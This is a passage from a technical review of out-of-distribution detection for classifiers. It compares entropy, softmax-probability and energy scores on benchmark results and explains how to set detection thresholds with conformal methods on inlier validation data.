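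Training pushes the classifier to put nearly all the probability on the correct class of each training image, so entropy should be low for inliers. Training doesn't do this for unfamiliar inputs, so we hope their probabilities will be more evenly spread. Computing the score takes a single pass through the classifier, which has to run anyway.

### Entropy, top probability, top logit and energy

Three other common scores use the same output layer. All four appear here with a sign that makes higher values more suspicious:

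| Score | Formula | Effect of adding 10 to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | None |
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $-\max_k p_k$ | None |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k a_k$ | Falls by 10 |
| Energy | $-\ln \sum_k e^{a_k}$ | Falls by 10 |

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, so entropy and MSP cannot distinguish them, while maximum logit and energy can. The scores are linked by

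$$-\ln \max_k p_k = \ln \sum_k e^{a_k} - \max_k a_k$$

Using the overall level of the logits helps if unfamiliar inputs produce lower logits across the board, and hurts if they produce higher ones.

Entropy and MSP also differ from each other once there are more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives two images a top probability of 0.5. For image A, it divides the other 0.5 equally among the nine remaining classes. For image B, it puts all of it on a single rival, as it might for a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. The entropies are

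$$H_A = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln 18 = 1.79, \qquad H_B = \ln 2 = 0.69$$

The two images get the same MSP score, but A has much higher entropy than B. If the top probability for A rises to 0.6, with the rest still spread evenly, its entropy is 1.55. Entropy still ranks A as more likely to be OOD, but MSP now ranks B higher. Entropy is therefore less likely than MSP to flag an input when the classifier is split between two classes, which is common among inliers. It is also less likely to flag an OOD image that happens to resemble two known classes.

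In practice, the choice between entropy and maximum softmax probability (MSP) seems to matter little. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution, which equals $\ln K - H(x)$ and so ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Its AUROC values were highly correlated with those of MSP. Most published figures are for MSP, and they are a reasonable guide to how well entropy performs, but they don't replace measuring it.

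### The softmax baseline

The same paper made MSP the standard baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing that a detector can use $p(y \mid x)$ without modeling $p(x)$.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers without modifying them to help detection. The one for MNIST had three layers of 256 units, and those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) were deep residual networks. The inliers were test images from the same dataset, and the OOD inputs were noise or images from other datasets, including SUN (photographs of scenes), Omniglot (handwritten characters) and notMNIST (letters in printed typefaces).

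| Trained on, tested on | AUROC | Mean top probability on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SUN | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, SUN | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST, Omniglot | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST, notMNIST | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST, gray CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 87% |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST, uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |

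The digit classifier gave Gaussian noise a mean top probability of 91%, which is far too high to be a realistic measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such values to the exponentials in the softmax function, which turn small differences between logits into large differences in probability. Detection still worked because the top probability was usually even higher for real digits. But a seemingly sensible cut-off, such as flagging every prediction below 50%, would miss most of the noise.

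The tests also covered text and speech. A film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. The speech results show a more basic limit, which is that a classifier's predictions contain little evidence that an input is unfamiliar if the input does not confuse the classifier. Background noise raised one speech network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. The network's average AUROC across the speech tests was 0.80, compared with 0.97 for a second detector that used reconstructions.

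MSP is also good at finding inliers that the classifier gets wrong. It ranked misclassified images above correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This is useful for withholding unreliable predictions, whatever the cause, but it leads to false alarms when the goal is only to detect OOD inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a trade-off in which many methods that beat MSP at detecting OOD inputs are worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions on inliers.

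### Temperature, number of classes and averaging

Dividing every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax function makes the probabilities more even if *T* is above 1. With *T* = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. The predicted class stays the same. With two classes, the ranking of inputs stays the same too, but with more classes it can change. At very high temperatures,

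$$H(x) \approx \ln K - \frac{1}{2T^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar a)^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean logit, so the score ranks inputs by how little their logits vary.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small, deliberate change to the input, and reported large and consistent gains over MSP. Later results were mixed. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standardized comparison of about 40 methods, ODIN did worse than MSP on images resembling CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.829 against 0.880) but better on images very different from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (0.895 against 0.852). Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the earlier methods whose settings researchers chose on the test data,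 which tends to produce optimistic results.

The maximum entropy rises with the number of classes, from 0.69 nats for two classes to 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand, so a threshold set for one classifier does not carry over to one with a different number of classes. Dividing by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but small probabilities still affect them. If the top class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy before dividing is 0.54 with ten classes and 1.02 with a thousand. A larger set of classes also contains more similar ones, so the classifier is uncertain about more inliers.

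Ensembles average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Dropout offers a cheaper imitation. It switches off randomly chosen units during training, and if one leaves it on afterward and runs the same input many times, the predictions vary and one can average them. For a distribution over network parameters $\theta$, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

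$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of their average is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.95 and 0.05 while the other gives 0.05 and 0.95, the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.49 of it. As with the Bayesian autoencoders described earlier, the hope is that the networks will disagree mainly on OOD inputs and not on ambiguous inliers. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the mean of the networks' entropies, so the threshold also has to be set using the entropy of averaged predictions.

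Longer training can make the score worse. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained agents on four levels of a video game and used the entropy of the agents' choice of action to detect other levels. They reasoned that an agent has to act less randomly in familiar situations to play well. Entropy on the training levels fell as the agents improved, but across the eight successful training runs, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78 after the first update and 0.52 to 0.76 after full training. Presumably entropy also fell on levels the agents had never seen.

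### Which label applies, and whether any does

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the main problem. Predictive entropy measures uncertainty about which known label is correct, but a detector has to determine whether the input comes from the training distribution. Entropy can be high for an input from that distribution and low for one from outside it.

Ambiguous inliers have high entropy. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and a classifier with a class for each can reasonably divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images to which several labels apply. Five models, from a small ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, made much less confident predictions on these images than on other inliers. Several scores based on the logits reached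 an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to separate the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

OOD inputs can also have low entropy. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it confidently classified many images of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs overlapped almost entirely with its confidence on real trucks. When two groups of inputs produce the same class probabilities, no function of those probabilities can separate them. Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes must learn to distinguish many more features than a two-class network, but they also did about as badly as guessing at detecting images from the "striped" category of Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces.

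Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average detection rate of 33.5% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On ImageNet-OOD, its detection rate ranged from 17% for ResNet-18 to 44% for the large DINOv2 model.

The most extreme result comes from BART, a text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. MSP and entropy each detected about 4% of inputs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is slightly worse than flagging inputs at random. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. BART may be confident on SNLI because its predictions are correct, and some users would not want those inputs flagged.

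### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

Scaling up the classifier improves detection slowly. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 54 networks and found that AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. The relationship was weaker above about 75% accuracy, where pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so those networks had already learned about the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

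To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate inliers from OOD images using the networks' internal features. Even with the unrealistic advantage of training on OOD images, and with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They describe the shortfall as irreducible because the features of some OOD images are indistinguishable from those of inliers. This claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. However, practical scores did even worse, and entropy is computed from the same features.

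A different objection applies to ensembles: disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about the right parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited inlier data, all plausible networks would agree, and the mutual information would be zero even for an OOD input. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that has a distribution over the parameters of its last layer. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. The argument applies to disagreement between models of one fixed design, and it doesn't rule out a useful gain with small datasets, where that disagreement is still substantial.

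Another remedy is outlier exposure, in which researchers train the classifier on OOD images as well as inliers. They penalize it when it doesn't spread its probability evenly over the classes for an OOD image. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this raised the AUROC on images resembling CIFAR-10 from 0.880 to 0.948. Li and colleagues confirm that it helps with most new classes, but not with MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers in training. Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.

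Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other." The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

### How the simple scores rank on current benchmarks

The critique does not imply that more elaborate detectors are better. Li and colleagues themselves chose MSP as an example partly because it remains highly competitive. Zhang and colleagues' results, which separate "near" OOD images that resemble the inliers from easier "far" ones, support this for the near group (AUROC values):

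| Inliers | OOD group | MSP | MSP with temperature | Energy | Best method needing no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
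| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 0.852 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.957 |

On near-OOD images, the best alternative beats MSP by less than 3 points, and which alternative is best varies by dataset. On far-OOD images, the gap can exceed 10 points. The table overstates the advantage of the alternatives because it uses the best method for each row, and nobody would know in advance which one to choose.

The type of classifier matters as much as the dataset. Three papers from 2026 measured these scores on other networks trained on ImageNet: *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), Hassan (2026), in *DAVIS*, and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Two of them also include SCALE, which rescales the activity of the last hidden layer before computing energy. The values below are average AUROCs over five OOD datasets:

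| Classifier | MSP | Energy | SCALE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.803 | 0.574 | – | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| ResNet-18 | 0.784 | 0.806 | – | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.825 | 0.756 | 0.563 | Hassan |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.827 | 0.875 | 0.918 | Hassan |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.920 | Hassan |
| Swin-T | 0.825 | – | 0.711 | *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* |

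SCALE is 9 to 11 points ahead of MSP on two networks and far behind it on two others. MSP stays between 0.78 and 0.83 on every network. It is rarely the best score, but it is a safer choice for a user who cannot test on OOD data. On Swin-T, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate was 42% for MSP, 55% for a modified form of entropy called GEN, and 61% for the paper's own method.

These averages hide how poorly all the scores do on difficult images. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with a ResNet-50 network, MSP has an AUROC of 0.721 and SCALE has 0.774 on SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-like photographs from other classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They searched its validation images for pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison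 barb (a freshwater fish) labeled "electric ray." Annotators confirmed 655 of them. Because these images come from the same source as the inliers, a detector cannot exploit differences in collection or processing.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight trained classifiers. The best combination of score and classifier used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance and had a detection rate of 35.6% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Mahalanobis-type distances were best for six of the eight classifiers. The researchers also tested eight models that, like CLIP, compare an image with class names. Among seven scores computed from the known class names alone, predictive entropy had the highest detection rate for four of the eight models, but its rate was at most 28%.

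In a further experiment that bears directly on Li and colleagues' argument, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the same models extra names for things outside the 1,000 classes and flagged an image if too much of its similarity fell on those names. The best score without extra names had an average detection rate of 22%. The rate rose to 41% with names that a language model proposed as close relatives of the known classes, and to 86% with the correct names of the OOD objects. Supplying the correct names requires knowing the OOD objects in advance, but the result suggests that the models had the visual information to recognize most of these images as different, and that scores restricted to the known labels did not use it.

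Benchmark results may also overstate performance on specialized data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both softmax and distance-based scores perform worse when the inliers come from a single narrow domain, such as medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection. The standard benchmarks don't show this because they use varied photographs.

### Confidence on simple images

Predictive entropy is computed from a classifier's *K* class probabilities. The score of a VAE or another generative model instead adds up a contribution from every pixel, so an image can get a low total just because its pixels are easy to predict. Entropy doesn't involve a sum over pixels, so it has no built-in bias toward scoring flat or low-contrast images as inliers.

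The results for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. MSP had an average AUROC of 0.907 over the four datasets in Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD group, which are MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures and a set of photographed places. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the value for each dataset must have been at least 0.62. The VAE with squared error, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, almost always ranked house numbers as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images.

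A classifier can be confident about a simple image. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Every pixel in an all-black image is 0, so the logits equal the constants. The entropy is then close to its maximum if the constants are nearly equal, and close to 0 if one is much larger than the rest. If the constants are all zero, doubling the brightness of a gray image doubles its logits, which has the same effect as halving the softmax temperature. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87, although the brighter image is no more complex. Deep networks are less predictable, but they can also respond strongly to a single simple feature, which may be why striped textures pass as inliers.

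Complexity is no protection either, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was highly confident even about images of random noise.

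## Setting the threshold on inlier validation data and testing across dataset pairs

Neither reconstruction loss nor predictive entropy has a natural cut-off. A squared error of 40 may be normal for one VAE and unusually high for another, and a round figure such as 50% is no more reliable as a threshold on a classifier's top probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that with ordinary anomaly scores, the false-alarm rate a threshold will produce is usually unclear until the system is in use. Setting the threshold on held-out inliers makes it possible to fix that rate in advance.

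### The procedure

1. Divide the inliers at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the model on the training set and settle every design choice, including the code size, the temperature and which end of the score counts as suspicious.
3. Score the validation images and set the cut-off so that a tolerable share of them, say 5%, lies above it.
4. Score the inlier test images and check that the false-alarm rate is close to the target.
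5. Score each OOD dataset with the same cut-off and report a separate detection rate for each.

CIFAR-10, for example, comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one can train on 40,000 and keep 10,000 for validation.

When inliers come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the random division should keep each group in a single set. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random puts near-copies of the validation frames into the training set, and the validation scores come out too low. Atoki and colleagues, whose counterfeit detector appeared in the section on reconstruction loss, did the equivalent with their 720 printed patterns, using 504 for training, 72 for validation and 144 for testing, so no test pattern had appeared in training.

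The cut-off also has to come from images the model has not trained on. DataEval's software tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* trains small networks on the digits 0 to 7 and sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training scores. On 1,000 test images of the same digits, the ordinary autoencoder flagged 7.3% and the VAE 6.1%, instead of the expected 5%. Chance alone would typically move these rates by about 0.7 points, so the autoencoder's excess is probably real and the VAE's may not be. DataEval's documentation page *OOD_VAE* describes a detector that treats all the training data as normal by default. This puts the cut-off at the highest training score, so a single strange training image can determine how much the detector lets through.

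### What the validation scores guarantee

With 10,000 validation scores and a 5% target, the cut-off is the 9,501st smallest score. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. For *n* validation scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rank of the cut-off as

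$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here 10,001 × 0.95 = 9,500.95, which rounds up to 9,501.

This works because a new inlier's score comes from the same distribution as the 10,000 validation scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places when they are all ranked together. The detector flags the inlier only if its score is in the top 500, which has a probability of 500/10,001, just under 5%. If the cut-off were the 9,500th score, the probability would be 501/10,001, just over 5%.

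The difference is trivial here, but it matters for small validation sets. With 100 validation scores, using the 95th smallest as the threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of 5.9%, while the 96th, which the rule selects, gives 4.95%. With fewer than 19 scores, none of them can serve as a threshold that guarantees an average rate of at most 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its error level as approximate.

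The same idea can give every input a p-value, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, propose. With *s* as the score, the formula is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the $x_i$ are the validation images. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 selects exactly the same inputs as the cut-off above. The p-value has the advantage of a common scale. A value of 0.01 means that about 1% of inliers look at least as strange, whether the score is a squared error or an entropy.

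This guarantee holds whatever the score's distribution, and however poorly the score separates inliers from OOD inputs. A detector that scored images with random numbers would satisfy it and would catch 5% of OOD inputs. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) states that its 5% cut-offs limit each detector's false alarms separately, but do not guarantee OOD detection or the joint error rate of several detectors. Three detectors with 5% cut-offs could together flag up to 15% of inliers.

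The guarantee is also an average over all the validation sets one might have drawn. Bates and colleagues object that this may not satisfy a company that has only one such set and will use it for years. For a given validation set, the true false-alarm rate is a fixed number that may be somewhat above or below the target. Across validation sets, it follows a known distribution,

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

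whose standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. For a 5% target this gives:

| Validation scores | Cut-off | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Range for 95% of validation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th smallest | 2.1 points | About 2% to 10% |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st smallest | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on SVHN's extra collection of more than 530,000 house numbers. They divided it into 53 validation sets of 10,000 images, set a cut-off from each with a target of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

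*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes about 1,000 validation points as enough for most purposes. In its example, which has a 10% target, the actual false-alarm rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. The relative error can be larger with a 5% target, where an unlucky set of 1,000 can raise the false-alarm rate by more than a quarter.

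Raising the cut-off gives more certainty that the true false-alarm rate is within the target. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that the true rate falls within a desired range, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) does similar calculations for small validation sets. With 10,000 validation scores, setting the cut-off at the 9,529th smallest gives 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5%. With 100 scores, the same confidence requires the 99th smallest, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% but makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

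All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that the validation images and future inliers could have arrived in any order. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle in its setting, where readings arrive as a time series. A new camera or a change of season can also break exchangeability. Checking the threshold on inlier test data reveals mistakes in the split or the code, but it will not reveal such a change if the test images come from the same collection as the validation images. With 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, the measured rate should nearly always be within about 0.6 percentage points of the target.

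### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

The false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR) converts directly into a detection rate when inliers are the positive class, as in Yang and colleagues' survey. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class instead, which changes what the metric measures. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that don't state which they use.

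| Positive class | What fixes the cut-off | What the reported FPR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | The detector accepts 95% of inliers | The share of OOD inputs it accepts, which is 100% minus the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| OOD inputs | The detector flags 95% of OOD inputs | The share of inliers it flags, which is the false-alarm rate |

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) follows the first convention, so it calls a flagged inlier a false negative, while Novello and colleagues follow the second. Only the first fits the procedure above, because the second sets the threshold on the OOD test set.

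The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose inlier scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A cut-off of 1.645 accepts 95% of inliers and 25% of OOD inputs, and the latter is the FPR under the first convention. Flagging 95% of OOD inputs requires lowering the cut-off to −0.29, which also flags 61% of inliers, the FPR under the second convention. If the two distributions had equal spread, both conventions would give the same FPR.

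### A matrix of training sets and test sets

A matrix with one row per training set and one column per test set shows at a glance which pairs researchers have tested. Here are the AUROC values that Yong and colleagues obtained for a VAE with squared error, rearranged in this form:

| Trained on | Tested on MNIST | Tested on Fashion-MNIST | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
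| MNIST | Inlier check | 0.999 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.987 | Inlier check | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | – | Inlier check | 0.045 |
| SVHN | – | – | 0.973 | Inlier check |

In a matrix of detection rates, the diagonal would hold the false-alarm rate on inlier test images. Each row uses one model and one cut-off. If a column has low values in several rows, its dataset probably gets low scores regardless of the training data.

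Both directions of a pair are necessary because a score can succeed in one direction without measuring familiarity at all. Suppose a score depends only on how hard an image is to reconstruct, so that every model gives the same image the same score. The AUROC for training on A and testing on B is the chance that a random image from B scores above one from A. In the other direction, it is the chance that the image from A scores higher. One of the two must happen if there are no ties, so

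$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) + \text{AUROC}(B \to A) = 1$$

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the sum is 0.045 + 0.973 = 1.018, close to what a score that ignored the training data would produce. Reporting only the model trained on SVHN would make the score look almost perfect. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the sum is 1.986, near the maximum of 2.

The DataEval tutorial instead lists detection methods in the rows of its results table and OOD sets in the columns. That layout is good for comparing methods, but it cannot show this problem because the training set never changes.

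### What a reversed score does at a fixed threshold

A reversed score is worse in use than its AUROC may suggest. Suppose the inlier losses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD losses have the same spread but a mean of −1.4. The difference between a random OOD loss and a random inlier loss then has mean −1.4 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

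$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.99) = 0.16$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is 1.645, which is 3.045 standard deviations above the OOD mean. The detection rate is therefore

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 + 1.4) = 1 - \Phi(3.045) \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. Flagging inputs at random would catch 5%, more than forty times as many. Lowering the cut-off doesn't rescue the detector. To catch half the OOD inputs it has to fall to −1.4, and at that level the detector also flags 92% of inliers.

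Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.84 and the detection rate to 40% on this dataset. But choosing to reverse it requires OOD examples, and the reversal would ruin the detector for other OOD data. On a second dataset with the same spread but a mean 3.29 standard deviations above the inlier mean, the original score has an AUROC of 0.99 and a detection rate of 95%, while the reversed score detects almost none of the OOD inputs. The section on corrections discusses another option, flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores.

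### Ranking and decisions

Two scores with the same AUROC can have different detection rates, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a detection rate is measured at one chosen cut-off. In the example with OOD mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the AUROC is 0.91 and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is 75%. If both distributions had a standard deviation of 1 and the AUROC were still 0.91, that detection rate would be 60%.

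Real detectors also show that a better average score or AUROC doesn't guarantee better detection at a given threshold. In the DataEval tutorial, the VAE gave the unfamiliar digits 8 and 9 a slightly higher average score than the familiar digits (0.1388 against 0.1336), yet it flagged a smaller share of them (4.8% against 6.1%). The tutorial trained the VAE for only three passes through the data, so this result is a poor guide to what a VAE can do. In the video-game experiments of Sedlmeier and colleagues, policy entropy after the first update had the highest AUROC in most runs. In one run, however, an autoencoder could catch over 40% of OOD states with no false alarms, which may be preferable when avoiding false alarms is a priority.

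Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one using ODIN and the other using SNGP, which has an output layer designed to account for distance from the training data. They set one cut-off for each classifier at a 5% false-alarm rate. The OOD sets were Tiny ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object), LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN.

| OOD dataset | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, detection rate | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, detection rate |
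|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 95.7% | 0.974 | 85.9% |
| LSUN | 0.979 | 88.6% | 0.991 | 95.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 49.1% | 0.991 | 95.1% |

An AUROC of 0.90 sounds respectable, but in this case the detector missed half the house numbers.

Averaging AUROC values over datasets hides failures even more. For example, values of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.16 have a mean of 0.78, which looks mediocre but harmless. Suppose inlier and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal variance, and the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 on all four datasets would catch about 29% of each, while the detector with the uneven values would catch 95% of each of the first three and 0.1% of the fourth. Averaging the uneven detector's detection rates would also hide the failure, since their mean is 71%. A table should therefore report results for every dataset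 pair. If there is room for only one summary number, the worst value is more useful than the mean.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a further measure that averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. A wide gap between inlier and OOD scores improves this measure, whereas a perfect AUROC shows only that at least one cut-off separates the test images. They acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the measure, even though it need not change any decision. The measure is therefore hard to compare across different kinds of score.

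### A case with a fixed threshold and a full sweep

Atoki and colleagues report their counterfeit detector's results both at a fixed cut-off and, as an AUROC, over a full sweep of cut-offs. The fixed cut-off, one standard deviation above the mean validation score, is the same for both printers. The table covers three ways of hiding the template from their diffusion model and two of the competing methods:

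| Detector | AUROC | Authentic prints rejected | Counterfeits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, whole template visible | 0.968 | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Diffusion, one checkerboard half covered | 0.971 | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Diffusion, each half covered in turn | 0.975 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Best competing method | 0.962 | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Energy-based competing method | 0.746 | 17.0% | 50.0% |

Covering one half of the template slightly improved the AUROC but let through about twenty times as many counterfeits. The difference between the final method and its best competitor is also clearer in the threshold results. When the researchers resampled the test patterns, the two methods' 95% intervals overlapped slightly for AUROC (0.959–0.988 and 0.952–0.972) but not for the average of the two error rates (3.9–7.3% and 8.5–12.7%).

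The full sweep remains useful because one standard deviation is an arbitrary choice of threshold. That threshold would produce about 16% false alarms if the scores were normally distributed, but here it produced 10%. With 144 authentic validation prints, the conformal rule for a 5% target would set the threshold at the 138th smallest score. The false-alarm rate would then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the detector would probably accept more counterfeits.

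The overall rate also obscures the difference between the two printers, whose rejection rates were 18% and 2%. A conformal cut-off has the same weakness because it controls false alarms only for inliers as a whole. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* therefore discusses setting a separate cut-off for each group. Here, each cut-off would be based on only 72 validation prints, and the system would have to choose which printer's cut-off to apply. It identified the right printer for 93% and 89% of authentic prints.

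A shared cut-off can fail badly. The energy-based method separated authentic prints from counterfeits well for each printer alone, but the two printers' scores lay in different ranges. With one cut-off for both, the method accepted every counterfeit made from the first printer's originals and none made from the second's.

The paper's term "missed" rate can also mislead, because it refers to the false-alarm rate, the share of authentic prints that the detector rejects.

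### Tuning, image processing and small samples

Making choices based on the OOD test set is an easy way to get overly optimistic results. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize the common practice of treating each dataset pair as a separate classification task, which can give every OOD set its own threshold, although a deployed detector has only one. They would allow tuning on a separate OOD dataset, provided that it plays no part in the final test. Three-dataset evaluations such as OD-test build on this idea.

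Even legitimate tuning of this kind can change the false-alarm rate at which detectors are compared. Using CIFAR-100 to choose ODIN's cut-off raised the detection rate on SVHN from 49% to 83%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Choosing the code size, the number of training steps or the sign of the score can leak information about the OOD set, just as choosing the cut-off can.

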